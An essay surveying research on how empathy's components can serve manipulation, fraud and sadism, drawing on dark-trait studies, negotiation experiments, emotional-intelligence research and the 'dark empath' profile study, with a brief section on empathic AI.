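# Empathy as an Instrument of Manipulation and Cruelty

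## The parts of empathy and the claims at issue

Empathy is a set of capacities for knowing, sharing or responding to what another person feels. Psychologists and philosophers have mostly studied it as a source of help and moral concern. In a smaller and newer literature, researchers examine how people use the same capacities to deceive, exploit or torment others, and whether the findings also apply to AI systems that read and respond to human emotion.

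A fraud case from Virginia shows why the word "empathy" needs care. In 2016 Richard Yaw Dorpe, a man from Ghana with a wife and daughter, met a 68-year-old woman, called E.F. in court papers, on a dating site for people over 50. Her husband had died of cancer the year before. Dorpe posed as "Jerry Linus", a jeweller who had moved to Virginia Beach after his own wife's death. The Miami Herald's *Romance scam left Virginia widow in ruins* recounts that he sent her flowers, then asked for a laptop, and then for $100,000 as a down payment on gold. After she sent both, he replied with more flowers and a love card. E.F. cashed out her retirement account and borrowed against her house. By January 2017 she had sent over $300,000, according to *Ghanaian National Sentenced for Online Romance Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia. Dorpe pleaded guilty to wire fraud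 in 2021 and was sentenced to 40 months in prison.

Whether Dorpe had empathy depends on which part of empathy we mean. He seems to have known what a recent widow would want to hear, and posing as a widower himself was a good choice. Prosecutors told the court that he did not care about the consequences for her. Dorpe tearfully told the court that he had not known how serious his crime was until he went to prison. If that was true, he understood her loneliness much better than the ruin he caused her.

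### Four responses to one piece of news

*Cognitive empathy* is knowing or correctly inferring what another person thinks and feels, with or without feeling anything oneself. *Affective empathy* is having a feeling that matches another person's because they have it, such as distress at their distress. *Empathic concern* is wanting another person's situation to improve for their sake. *Counter-empathy* is having a feeling opposite to another person's, such as pleasure at their pain or annoyance at their joy.

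Each part of empathy can occur without the others. Suppose a woman tells her office that the firm is letting her go. She jokes about it, but she is frightened about the rent. One colleague recognizes her fear, feels little himself, and wonders who will get her desk. He has only cognitive empathy. Another arrives late and misses the news, but the strain in her voice unsettles him, and he spends the afternoon on edge without knowing why. Her manager believes the joke and stays in a good mood, but he writes to a friend who is hiring because he wants her to be all right. An old rival wrongly imagines that she feels humiliated and enjoys the thought.

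Some of these cases are open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* would class the man on edge under emotional contagion, the process by which a newborn cries at another newborn's cry. It reserves "proper" empathy for people who are aware that their feeling comes from someone else. The broad definition of affective empathy covers both, but the narrow one excludes his case.

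The manager's case is less contentious. According to the same encyclopedia, a detached recognition of someone's need may be enough for sympathy, which many psychologists call empathic concern. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), the social psychologist Daniel Batson gives a clearer example in a reply to comments on his essay. People feel concern for an unconscious accident victim, who at that moment has no feeling for anyone to share.

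The rival's mistake does not rule out counter-empathy, which *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy* (Siamro and Jordan, 2025) defines as a reaction to the emotions a person *assumes* others to have. The paper divides counter-empathy into schadenfreude (enjoying others' misfortunes), gluckschmerz (discomfort at their good fortune) and affective sadism, a more active form in which a person sets out to deepen someone's distress or spoil their happiness. The questionnaire for affective sadism includes the statement "I like to kick people when they're down."

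A colleague who hears the news and lies awake worrying about his own job shows none of the four. Psychologists call his reaction personal distress, which is concern for oneself set off by another person's trouble. People usually have several of these responses at once. The Stanford entry describes a mourner at the funeral of a friend's child who catches the sadness in the room, imagines how the parents feel, feels sorry for them, and also resents having to be there on a busy day.

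### Why people disagree about who has empathy

The psychologist Edward Titchener introduced the English word "empathy" in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". David Hume and Adam Smith had written about much the same things in the eighteenth century under the name of sympathy, a word Hume alone used in at least four senses, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics*. Later definitions of empathy were just as broad. In 1969 the psychologist Ezra Stotland defined it as reacting emotionally because one perceives that another person is having, or is about to have, an emotion, which would include a rival gloating over that person's distress.

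Many disputes about empathy come from different uses of the word rather than disagreement about facts. Batson's essay drew a reply from the primatologist Frans de Waal, who used the financial fraudster Bernard Madoff as an example. De Waal wrote that Madoff could take other people's perspectives and understand what they wanted, and so had all the cognitive components of empathy. In de Waal's view, Madoff lacked the emotional connection and so was not empathic. Someone who uses "empathy" to mean cognitive empathy would call him empathic.

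Batson answered that he and de Waal were talking about different phenomena. By empathy, de Waal meant feeling *as* another feels, while Batson meant feeling *for* them. But they also disagreed about what leads people to help. De Waal held that people help because they identify with someone, so that the other's situation becomes partly their own. Batson thought this was a possible route to concern but not a necessary one. In an experiment he ran with colleagues, undergraduate women read about a volunteer helping "Kayla" recover from a badly broken leg. Depending on the version, Kayla was a fellow student, a three-year-old child, an adult dog or a puppy. The women rated the student as most similar to themselves, yet reported the least concern for her: 4.25 on a seven-point scale, against 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy. So concern did not follow perceived similarity.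 The result is weaker evidence about shared feeling, since a reader might share a puppy's pain without thinking she is much like a puppy.

Questionnaire results have the same ambiguity. In *Pretending to Be Better Than They Are?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) gave a standard empathy questionnaire to 34 imprisoned fraudsters in China and 31 people outside prison. The two groups had nearly the same total score (about 62 and 63) and nearly the same score for empathic concern. The fraudsters scored higher on perspective-taking, a self-report of how readily one adopts other people's points of view (17.5 against 15.8). Even in this one small study, then, how fraudsters' empathy compares with other people's depends on which score is used. These results are not very secure, because the perspective-taking difference was barely statistically significant. The prisoners also described themselves as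 less manipulative than the outsiders did, which is a reason to doubt their self-reports.

Some scales build a theory of empathy into their scoring. The widely known Affective and Cognitive Measure of Empathy counts schadenfreude and scorn as the low end of empathy. Siamro and Jordan object that the low end is indifference, and that enjoying someone's misery is a separate disposition that needs its own measure.

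### Dark traits, manipulation and sadism

Much of the evidence about empathy and harm comes from research on dark traits. In 2002 the psychologists Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams grouped three of them as the "dark triad". Machiavellianism is a cynical, calculating way of treating people as instruments. Narcissism combines grandiosity and entitlement with a need for admiration, and psychopathy combines callousness with impulsiveness and little fear or remorse. Adding everyday sadism makes the "dark tetrad". Researchers measure all four traits in the general population, at levels that imply no psychiatric diagnosis. A common questionnaire, the Short Dark Tetrad, has seven statements for each trait. *Short Dark Tetrad* (Dębski, Pałczyński and colleagues, 2026) prints all 28. "Flattery is a good way to get people on your side" counts towards Machiavellianism, and "I tend to dive in, then ask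 questions later" towards psychopathy. Among 931 Polish adults, the model that best fitted the answers combined four separate traits with a common antagonistic core. Dębski and colleagues also report the objection that the label "dark" is sensational and stigmatising, and note that some researchers prefer "antagonistic" or "aversive".

Descriptions of psychopathy usually include deficient empathy, so the link between dark traits and low empathy is partly a matter of definition. This makes it more surprising that some people, whom researchers call *dark empaths*, score high on dark traits and also on empathy questionnaires.

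*Manipulation* has no agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main proposals into those that treat it as bypassing a person's reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and finds everyday cases that each one misses. Subliminal advertising would bypass reason if it worked, but a guilt trip doesn't, and nagging involves no trick. A workable definition, close to one the philosopher Joel Rudinow offered in 1978, is influencing someone by exploiting their emotions, weaknesses or false beliefs instead of giving them good reasons. Dorpe did all of this when he invented a dead wife and exploited a widow's affection. An appeal to emotion is not manipulative in itself, however. A graphic picture of a smoker's lungs works through fear, but few people would call it manipulative, presumably because the fear is appropriate.

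A manipulator need not want anyone to suffer. Dorpe's scheme would have made just as much money if E.F. had not minded the loss. *Sadism* differs because the sadist takes pleasure in the suffering. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) argued that this pleasure is not confined to criminals and sexual fetishists. They called the milder form *everyday sadism*, a disposition, below any clinical threshold, to enjoy hurting others or seeing them hurt. The questionnaires measure it rather loosely. On the Short Dark Tetrad, for example, a taste for violent films and video games raises a person's sadism score, even though it harms nobody.

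Everyday sadism and counter-empathy overlap, but Siamro and Jordan distinguish between them. Counter-empathy is by definition a response to someone's emotional state, while they argue that people high in everyday sadism are likely to act aggressively whether the target looks miserable or happy.

### Three claims about empathy and harm

Writers on the harmful uses of empathy make three different claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

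The mildest claim is that empathy, mainly cognitive empathy, is *useful* for harm. Batson mentions the chess player and the negotiator, who imagine themselves in an opponent's position to thwart the opponent's plans. *Cognitive Empathy and the Dark Triad* (Duradoni, Gursesli and colleagues, 2023) starts from the hypothesis that people with dark traits would benefit from the same skill when they manipulate. This mildest claim doesn't imply that the skill makes anyone hostile, or that hostile people usually have it.

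A much stronger claim is that some kinds of cruelty, namely sadism and its relatives, are *impossible* without empathy. Nobody claims this about cruelty in general, since a person can do terrible damage through inattention. The argument is that a sadist must have some sense of the victim's suffering to enjoy it. Much then depends on which part of empathy that sense belongs to and whether it has to be accurate, since the office rival enjoyed a humiliation she had only imagined.

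Lastly, empathy itself may sometimes *cause* harm, in that a person does something bad they would not have done had they empathised less. The literary scholar Fritz Breithaupt is the best-known defender of this view. *The Bad Things We Do because of Empathy* (2018) describes how a bystander to a conflict picks a side, often within a fraction of a second, then adopts its point of view, and then comes to share its feelings. The other side now looks worse than before, and some bystanders, who may be full of concern but only for the side they picked, go on to attack it.

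The three claims about empathy are independent, and each needs different evidence. Similarly, a car is useful to a bank robber and necessary for a hit-and-run, but neither fact shows that cars turn people into criminals. A test of usefulness would compare people of equal ill will to see whether those who read emotions better do more damage. A single clear case of a sadist with no grasp of suffering would disprove the claim that sadism is impossible without it, but a correlation, however strong, could not establish that claim. The causal claim needs evidence that harm rises when empathy does, with other motives held steady.

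Even careful authors draw the lines in different places. Breithaupt defines empathy as co-experiencing another's situation, so he leaves outwitting opponents off his main list of harms and would include it only if the definition were widened to cover cognitive empathy. He lists sadism as something people do because of empathy, although an observer who enjoys sharing someone's pain could equally illustrate the claim about impossibility.

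### The belief that more empathy means more kindness

All three claims conflict with the common belief that empathy makes people kind and that cruelty comes from a lack of it. Breithaupt notes that authors including Steven Pinker and Martha Nussbaum have treated empathy as a major force for improving the world. Siamro and Jordan say it is widely believed that cruelty stems partly from a failure to empathise. Barack Obama called the ability to see through somebody else's eyes "the most important quality that we need in America right now".

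Experiments support a narrower version of the belief. Batson spent some 35 years testing whether empathic concern produces a genuine wish to help, and judged the evidence for this to be strong. He knew of no evidence that the other things called empathy produce this wish, except by promoting concern. Commenting on Obama's remark, he observed that imagining oneself in another's place can lead to compassion, but also to a better move against an opponent, or to condemning people for not coping as well as one thinks one would have.

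People now extend the belief to machines, reasoning that if empathy makes people kind, an AI with more of it should treat people better. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (Schaich Borg and Read, 2024) quotes one author who says an AI "must use empathy to make decisions" if it is to reach general intelligence. It also cites others who suggest that artificial empathy could improve on human empathy, since it would tire less and might favour its own group less.

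*Empathic AI* usually means an AI system that infers people's feelings and responds to them. The term does not imply that the system feels anything. *Felt empathy*, meaning affective empathy that is experienced and not just modelled or expressed, is a further possibility, though some would call it remote. Companies already sell products with quite different abilities as empathic AI. Schaich Borg and Read mention one company that offers tools for measuring emotion from sound and video, and another that promises "human empathy in every interaction" with its automated customer-service agents. They also describe what people might want from an AI that provides therapy or long-term care. On some accounts, patients in these settings benefit only if they sense that the carer has real feelings about their suffering and is motivated to help. In a person, recognising distress, sounding sympathetic and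 wanting to help often go together, but a developer can build an AI that recognises distress and sounds sympathetic without wanting to help.

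## How knowing what someone feels serves helpers and exploiters alike

Some healers on the Micronesian islands of Yap find pain by touch and can judge its strength and kind, even when the patient tries to hide it. Throop and Zahavi describe these healers in *Dark and Bright Empathy* to show that people can empathise through the hands as well as the eyes. They also imagine an interrogator or torturer who is just as alert to small changes in a face. The healer and the torturer both need to know what the other person is going through, but they want opposite things for that person.

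### Skill and motive in one sum

Some simple arithmetic makes this more exact. Suppose that an agent values an action at

own gain + *w* × estimated change in the other person's welfare

Here *w* is how much the other person's gain or loss counts for the agent. A carer has a positive *w* and an indifferent agent has a *w* of zero. A sadist has a negative *w*, so someone else's loss adds to the value of the action. Cognitive empathy affects the sum only through the estimate. Getting better at reading people improves the estimate but does not change *w*.

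Take the woman who jokes about losing her job. Suppose she is either frightened about money or ashamed that the firm chose her, and that the two are equally likely. An act that matches her state changes her welfare by 10 units, and an act that misses changes it by 2. An agent who reads her state correctly with probability *p* therefore changes her welfare, on average, by

10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 8*p*

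An agent who is only guessing has a *p* of 0.5 and an average effect of 6. At a *p* of 0.9, the effect rises to 9.2, a gain of 3.2 units for a carer or a sadist. For a carer, the units measure relief. If the other person is worried about the rent, offering her a loan helps far more than praising her work. For a sadist, the units measure harm, and a remark about evictions hurts her more than a remark about her work.

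An indifferent seller benefits too. Suppose his pitch works 60% of the time when it matches the customer's state and 20% of the time when it doesn't. He makes a sale with probability 0.2 + 0.4*p*, which is 40% if he guesses and 56% at a *p* of 0.9. His *w* is zero, so he doesn't care whether the 16 extra buyers per hundred customers are glad afterwards. They probably are if the product is good, but if it is Richard Dorpe's imaginary gold, he has defrauded 16 more people.

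Accuracy can also determine whether anyone acts at all. If the carer has a *w* of 0.5, each unit of the woman's relief is worth half a unit to him. If helping her takes 4 units of time and trouble, he won't do it when he is guessing, because the 6 units of relief he expects to give her are worth only 3 to him. Once *p* passes 0.75, the relief he expects is worth more than the trouble, so he helps. A sadist with a *w* of −0.5, who risks a reprimand that would be a loss of 4 units to him, makes the same calculation and turns cruel at the same level of skill. So better reading can cause harm that would not otherwise have happened, without making anyone more malicious.

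Averages can hide all this. In the simpler case without costs, suppose a firm has nine carers for every sadist, each with one target. Training that raised everyone's *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise the average benefit per target from 4.8 units to about 7.4. The training would look like a success, although each sadist's target would be 3.2 units worse off. If there were as many sadists as carers, the average would be zero before and after training, and a researcher who only correlated skill with kindness might conclude that skill made no difference. The model predicts an interaction in which skill goes with more help among people who wish others well and more harm among people who wish them ill.

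The most questionable assumption is that *w* stays fixed, because a colleague who works out how frightened the woman is may begin to care about her.

### Hunters and scammers

In 2015 the anthropologists Nils Bubandt and Rane Willerslev argued from fieldwork that people often use empathy to deceive, and that scholars had almost entirely overlooked this. Their two main cases were political violence in Indonesia and hunting in Siberia, where hunters take up an animal's point of view to trick it. A Yukaghir hunter wears elk hide and copies an elk's movements so that the elk comes towards him instead of running away. He needs a good idea of what an elk notices and what reassures it. He wants the meat and need not want the animal to suffer, so he is closer to the indifferent seller than to the sadist.

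Bubandt and Willerslev extended the argument to internet scammers and everyday seducers, and Throop and Zahavi object to this extension. They define empathy as a direct, perceptual grasp of another person's experience, usually face to face. A seducer can watch his target's face and posture, but an online scammer hardly ever sees the victim. By their definition, someone like Dorpe, who finds his victim on a dating site, relies mostly on imagination and inference. Throop and Zahavi also complain that the term "cognitive empathy" covers any way of finding out what is in another person's mind, however theoretical, which makes it too broad to identify anything distinctive.

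This complaint about a word is reasonable, but it makes little difference to the victim. In the model, a correct inference from a dating profile raises *p* just as much as a correct reading of a face. Throop and Zahavi agree with Bubandt and Willerslev that empathy can serve deception, and they also argue that knowing a feeling need not involve sharing it. They ask how plausible it is that someone attacked by a furious man must become furious to recognise his fury.

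Throop and Zahavi also object that none of this is new. The German philosopher Max Scheler argued a century earlier that one can empathise with a person while remaining indifferent to his plight. They write that in showing that empathy is not always virtuous, Bubandt and Willerslev "are beating a horse long dead". Phenomenologists may consider the point settled, but politicians and the makers of empathic AI still often assume that empathy is always virtuous.

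### What negotiators gain from understanding each other

Cases like these show that understanding can help a deceiver, but not how much, because nobody observes the same hunter with less insight into elks. Negotiation experiments come closer to showing this, since researchers can change what negotiators pay attention to and then measure how much they earn.

*Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues, 2008) compared perspective-taking with empathy in three studies of MBA students on negotiation courses. The paper used "perspective-taking" to mean considering how an opponent sees things, and "empathy" to mean connecting with the opponent emotionally.

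In the first study, 70 students paired off to negotiate the sale of a petrol station. The buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so they could not agree on price alone. But the seller was planning a sailing trip and would need a job afterwards, and the buyer needed managers for the station. Pairs who discovered this could agree on a lower price plus a job, and 24 of the 35 pairs did.

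A week later the students filled in a personality questionnaire. Pairs who scored higher on perspective-taking had been more likely to find the deal, though this result was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .050). Pairs who scored higher on empathy had been somewhat less likely to find it, but not significantly so. The empathy items measured roughly what Batson calls empathic concern, such as whether people feel sorry for others who have problems. When the researchers looked at the two roles separately, only the buyer's perspective-taking mattered, probably because the buyer has to draw out the seller's plans.

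In the second study, with 76 new pairs, Galinsky and colleagues therefore gave special instructions only to the buyers. They told one group to concentrate on their own role, a second to try to understand what the sellers were feeling, and a third to try to understand what the sellers were thinking and what their interests were. In the first group, 39% of pairs reached a deal, compared with 54% in the second and 76% in the third. The difference between the first and third groups was statistically significant, but the difference between the second and third, the paper's main contrast, was not (p = .089).

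The sellers also rated how well the buyers had treated them, on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction was highest when buyers had thought about the sellers' feelings (6.3), followed by when they had thought about the sellers' interests (5.7), and lowest in the control group (5.0). However, thinking about the sellers' feelings did not clearly produce more deals.

In the third study, 73 pairs played a recruiter and a job candidate negotiating eight issues. On some issues their interests were opposed, and on others they wanted the same thing without knowing it. The rest allowed for trades. For example, a bonus was worth up to 4,000 points to the candidate and only 1,600 to the recruiter, while the values for vacation time were reversed. Both therefore did better if the candidate got the bonus and accepted fewer days off. This time only the recruiters received special instructions.

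| What the recruiter tried to imagine | Recruiter's points | Candidate's points | Joint points | Pairs reaching the maximum of 13,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special (control) | 5,515 | 5,446 | 10,961 | 12% |
| How the candidate's situation would feel | 5,092 | 6,619 | 11,711 | 22% |
| What the candidate was thinking | 6,220 | 5,930 | 12,150 | 40% |

Recruiters who considered what the candidate was thinking earned about 700 points more than the control group, and their candidates earned about 480 more, as one would expect if the recruiters' estimates had improved and their motives had not changed. Recruiters who imagined what the candidate was feeling earned about 420 points less than the control group, while their candidates earned almost 1,200 more. That looks more like a rise in *w*, as if these recruiters had begun to count the candidate's points as partly their own. But the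 drop in their own earnings was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

In this exercise, better understanding earned both sides more points than the control group, because some points were available that neither side could find alone. If two people are dividing a fixed sum, whatever one gains by reading the other comes out of the other's share. A fraud like Dorpe's is worse, because the victim gets nothing for her money. Galinsky and colleagues also suggest that the person who gains the most for himself would be a perspective-taker whose opponent already feels empathy for him. They did not test that pairing, but it roughly describes a con man with a generous victim.

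Galinsky and colleagues counted deals and points but did not measure how accurately anyone had read the other side, which is the evidence most important to the model. Telling a person to imagine someone's thoughts may make him more accurate, or it may just make him ask more questions. The instructions also don't fit neatly into the usual divisions of empathy. Trying to understand what a seller feels uses cognitive empathy, just as trying to understand his thoughts does, and a buyer could do it without caring about the seller.

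Three of the four researchers later studied the subject again with a colleague, Carpenter. The Glass Hammer's *When to Use Your Head and When to Use Your Heart* describes this follow-up, which found that perspective-taking works best when success depends on understanding an opponent's strategic intent, and that emotional empathy has its own place in negotiation. This limits the first result more than it confirms it, and the follow-up is not an independent check because so much of the original team took part.

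### When people imagine a rival's tactics

The model assumes that knowing what someone feels does not change a person's motives. Jason Pierce and colleagues suspected in 2013 that trying to take another person's perspective during a competition makes people less ethical, because it draws their attention to what the other person might do to them. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Dark Side of Empathy* describes two of their experiments.

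In the first study, 70 MBA students recalled either someone they had competed with or someone they had cooperated with, then imagined negotiating with that person. Some considered how they themselves would approach the negotiation, and others imagined what tactics the other person would use. All then reported how willing they would be to use ethically questionable tactics. Imagining the other person's tactics made students more willing if they had recalled a competitor, but not if they had recalled someone they had cooperated with.

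A negotiator who expects the other side to lie will expect to lose by being honest. This changes the "own gain" part of the sum, while *w* can stay the same, so the students need not have been sadistic or even selfish. On this reading, they were mostly defending themselves.

The second experiment makes that explanation harder to accept. After similar exercises, 233 MBA students had four minutes to solve four anagrams: CRKO, LABEVE, DSLIE and FTOEER. Only the first and third have solutions, such as "rock" and "slide", so anyone who reported solving more than two was lying. Among students who had imagined the other person's tactics, those who thought of a competitor were more likely to exaggerate than those who thought of a former partner. But the competitor had nothing to do with the anagrams, so lying about them gave no protection against him. The exercise seems to have loosened the students'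 standards more generally, at least for a few minutes.

These experiments did not measure accuracy, because the students worked from memory and nobody checked whether the remembered rival would have used the tactics they imagined. Some may have become less ethical because they misjudged their rival. The perspective-taking task also asked specifically about tactics, and students who imagined a rival's worries instead might have reacted differently. The first experiment divided seventy people among four conditions, an average of fewer than twenty in each, so it could easily have missed a modest effect among the cooperators. Still, the direction of the results gives some reason to doubt that understanding an opponent always softens hostility.

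### Emotional intelligence and Machiavellianism

A fairer test of the model would measure people's skill and motives separately, and see whether the skill's effects depend on the motives. The closest work to this is research on emotional intelligence, a broader set of abilities that includes recognising emotions, understanding their causes and managing them. *The Jekyll and Hyde of emotional intelligence* (Côté, DeCelles and colleagues, 2011) focuses on one part of it, emotion-regulation knowledge, which is knowing how best to change emotions so that a situation turns out well.

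To measure moral identity, researchers asked people how central kindness and compassion were to their sense of who they were. The participants then played a game in which each chose how many points to take from a common pool. Taking more points gave a player a better chance in a lottery, but if everyone took the maximum there would be no lottery, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*. People with a stronger moral identity treated the group better, and this link was stronger among those who knew more about regulating emotion.

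The other study replaced moral identity with Machiavellianism, measured by agreement with statements such as "anyone who completely trusts anyone else is asking for trouble". Participants also reported whether they had done things like publicly embarrassing someone at work. More Machiavellian people had treated their colleagues worse, and the link was again stronger among those with more emotion-regulation knowledge.

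Together, these findings are close to the predicted interaction. Côté said of them, "Emotional intelligence is not character." They imply that when an employer pays for training in emotional skills, the effect depends on who attends. The Association for Psychological Science suggests combining such training with enforced rules of conduct.

I would want more before treating this as proof that reading people makes exploiters more effective.

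The participants reported their own misconduct, so the skilled Machiavellians may have been franker about it. The second study was also correlational, and the skill includes control over one's own emotions. A man who stays calm while he humiliates a colleague may succeed through self-control, without any special insight into her feelings.

Yuki Nozaki and Masuo Koyasu observed behaviour directly, in an experiment that Scientific American's *Using empathy to use people* describes. Each participant played a game of virtual catch with three other players, two of whom snubbed the participant and the remaining player. Afterwards the participant could advise this fellow victim on whether to give up money to punish one of the culprits. Here too, skill mattered in combination with a motive. Emotionally intelligent participants who wanted revenge encouraged the fellow victim to take it for them. Even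 if the punishment was deserved, the fellow victim paid for revenge that the participant wanted.

In a study of 594 people, Nagler and colleagues (2014) found that narcissism and psychopathy changed how particular emotional skills were related to emotional manipulation. This supports the general idea that personality traits and emotional skills interact, but it is not a straightforward replication of Côté's study, which examined Machiavellianism.

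A manipulator evidently does not need to be above average at reading people. Austin, Farrelly and colleagues (2007), in *Emotional intelligence, Machiavellianism and emotional manipulation*, found that more Machiavellian people had lower emotional intelligence, both on questionnaires and on a performance test. The questionnaire result has held up well. O'Connor and Athota (2013), in *The intervening role of agreeableness*, say that earlier research had repeatedly found the negative link. By contrast, Sara Konrath and colleagues, whose work Scientific American also covers, found that people with a more exploitative kind of narcissism were better at judging emotions from the eyes.

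Austin and colleagues also wrote a scale for emotional manipulation. BBC Science Focus' *Is it human nature to be manipulative?* quotes statements from it, including "I know how to play two people off against each other" and "I can pay someone compliments to get in their good books". Machiavellian people scored higher on the scale, but scores were unrelated to emotional intelligence.

This finding does not necessarily count against the model, in which skill increases manipulation only among people who want to manipulate others. Across everybody, the relation should therefore be positive but diluted. It may have been too weak to detect, or the lower emotional intelligence of the more Machiavellian people may have masked it. But the finding would also make sense if emotional intelligence were no use to manipulators. A single correlation across everybody cannot separate these explanations.

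The wording of the scale adds to the difficulty, because a person can know how to play two people off against each other and never do it, and a clumsy schemer may wrongly think he is good at it. Hyde and Grieve (2014), in *Able and willing*, rewrote ten of the statements to ask about willingness and gave both versions to 234 people, 193 of them women. Their distinction is close to the one between *p* and *w*, except that both answers still come from the manipulator. Austin and colleagues noted that it was not yet known how often Machiavellian people succeed in manipulating others. To find out, researchers would also have to follow the targets and record whom they trusted and what they lost as a result.

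## People who combine dark traits with high empathy

In 2021 Nadja Heym of Nottingham Trent University and her colleagues reported that a sizeable minority of people are "dark empaths", who score high on both dark traits and empathy. Psychologists had mostly expected people with dark traits to have little empathy. Newspapers soon described dark empaths as unusually dangerous.

### How closely dark traits go with low empathy

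*Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) pooled 14 studies, with 5,328 healthy volunteers in total, to see how each dark trait relates to each kind of empathy. The table gives the average correlations, where 0 means no relation and −1 means a perfect inverse relation.

| Trait | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | 0.06 (not significant) | −0.13 |
| Machiavellianism | −0.09 | −0.29 |
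| Psychopathy | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People with dark traits are thus more likely to lack affective empathy than cognitive empathy. But on average they show no sign of understanding others better than most people do, except perhaps narcissists. Duradoni and colleagues found much the same pattern when they counted the results of the studies they reviewed. About 90% of the studies on psychopathy and 80% of those on Machiavellianism reported a negative link with cognitive empathy, while more than half of those on narcissism reported a positive one.

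The correlations behind these averages vary a good deal between studies. Shukla and Upadhyay used the spread of past results to estimate the range in which the true correlation in a new study would probably fall. The range was fairly narrow for Machiavellianism and affective empathy (−0.39 to −0.20) but wide for psychopathy and cognitive empathy (−0.64 to 0.18), so some groups of people high in psychopathy may understand others well. Differences between questionnaires did not explain the spread.

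Even the strongest of these correlations leaves room for plenty of exceptions. If two traits follow a bell curve and have a correlation of *r*, the share of people who are above average on both is

1/4 + arcsin(*r*) / 2π

If psychopathy and affective empathy were uncorrelated, a quarter of the population would be above average in both. With a correlation of −0.35, the most negative in the table, the share would still be about 19%. Such people are therefore unsurprising, but it would take evidence to show that they form a distinct group or do more harm than other people with dark traits.

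All this relies on self-reports, which are a particular problem for cognitive empathy. Shukla and Upadhyay cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Murphy and Lilienfeld, which found that people's ratings of their own cognitive empathy barely correlated with their performance on tests of it.

### Sorting people by their pattern of answers

A correlation describes how two traits vary together across a whole sample. To find people with particular combinations of traits, Heym and her colleagues used *latent profile analysis*, a statistical method that groups people by their pattern of scores.

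The researcher first assumes that the sample is a mixture of several hidden groups, each with its own average on every scale. Software then adjusts the averages and group sizes to make the observed scores as probable as possible. It also calculates each person's probability of belonging to each group. If someone has an 80% chance of being in one group and a 20% chance of being in another, researchers often just assign that person to the likelier one.

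The researcher has to choose the number of groups. The usual procedure is to run the analysis with one group, then two, then three, and compare the results. Extra groups always improve the fit, so researchers use measures that penalise them. A common one is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = −2 ln *L* + *m* ln *n*

Here *L* is the likelihood of the data under the model, *m* is the number of quantities the model estimates, and *n* is the number of people. A lower BIC is better. With eight scores per person, each extra group adds nine quantities (eight averages and a group size). In a sample of 991 people, an extra group therefore has to improve the fit by about 62 points to be worth including.

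### The four groups in Heym's study

The term "dark empath" comes from *The Dark Empath* (2021), by Heym, Kibowski and colleagues. They combined four online surveys with 991 participants in total. Most participants in the first survey were students, and those in the last two were online workers paid fifty cents each.

Everyone filled in a 27-statement questionnaire on the dark triad and a 31-statement questionnaire on empathy. The empathy questionnaire gives separate scores for two kinds of cognitive empathy, *perspective-taking* (seeing what others feel) and *online simulation* (imagining oneself in their place). It also gives scores for three kinds of affective empathy: catching other people's moods, responding to the feelings of people nearby, and responding to feelings in more detached settings such as films.

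The researchers settled on four groups:

- 331 "typicals", with lower dark traits and average empathy
- 357 "empaths", with lower dark traits and high empathy
- 175 dark empaths, with high dark traits and high empathy
- 128 people with high dark traits and low empathy, whom the paper calls the traditional dark triad

The statistics did not clearly favour four groups. The BIC fell from 14,147 with four groups to 14,055 with five and 13,995 with six, so it was still improving when the researchers stopped. A second test supported five groups but not six. Heym and colleagues rejected the five-group solution because one group contained only 1.8% of the sample, or about 18 people, which was too few for the later comparisons. People in that group were low in empathy, narcissism and psychopathy but average in Machiavellianism. Small group size is a common and practical reason for stopping at four,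 but it is little evidence of how many kinds of people there are.

The dark empaths scored high on both affective and cognitive empathy, so they don't match the popular picture of a cold observer who understands feelings without having any. They reported catching other people's moods and being moved by them. However, the questionnaire did not measure empathic concern, so some of what they reported may be personal distress.

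The paper reports that 19.3% of its volunteers were dark empaths, although 175 out of 991 is closer to 18%. Journalists often repeat that about a fifth of people are dark empaths, but the figure describes only these volunteers. The share was 10% in one survey and 27% in another. The psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman, discussing the study in *Do dark empaths exist?* (2020), warned that researchers would need larger samples before applying the figure to the general population. About half of the men fell into one of the two dark groups, compared with fewer than a fifth of the women.

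In further comparisons, each using one of the surveys, the dark empaths looked about as dark as the low-empathy group. On a longer questionnaire, they averaged 49.80 for the callous side of psychopathy, against 49.81 for the low-empathy group. The two groups also scored the same on Machiavellian tactics. The dark empaths were less anxious than the low-empathy group, took more pleasure in company, and were more agreeable, though less agreeable than the typicals. They also judged themselves more harshly than the typicals did, hence the paper's remark that dark empaths "are bad and they know it".

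### Whether dark empaths are the most dangerous

The New Daily's *There's a new psychopath in town. And he's so sweet it's scary* (2022) described dark empaths as less aggressive but "especially dangerous because they're hard to spot". But in an article carried by Medical Xpress (2022), members of Heym's team questioned the dark empath's reputation as "the most dangerous personality profile".

The best evidence in the original study comes from one survey of 301 people, who reported how often in the past year they had excluded others socially, made malicious jokes about them, or made them feel guilty. Each answer ran from 1 (never) to 5 (regularly), and the table gives average totals.

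| Group | People | Guilt induction (6–30) | Malicious humour (9–45) | Social exclusion (10–50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark traits, low empathy | 17 | 17.5 | 23.9 | 26.4 |
| Dark empaths | 31 | 10.3 | 14.5 | 16.0 |
| Typicals | 117 | 8.4 | 12.8 | 14.4 |
| Empaths | 136 | 8.3 | 11.8 | 14.2 |

On all three measures the dark empaths were much closer to the typicals than to the low-empathy dark group. They induced guilt significantly more often than the typicals. They also reported more malicious humour, but this difference disappeared under a stricter test that allowed for the number of comparisons. Dark empaths and typicals did not differ significantly in social exclusion. On this evidence the dark empaths were not the most aggressive people in the study, even at inducing guilt, where insight into feelings should be most useful.

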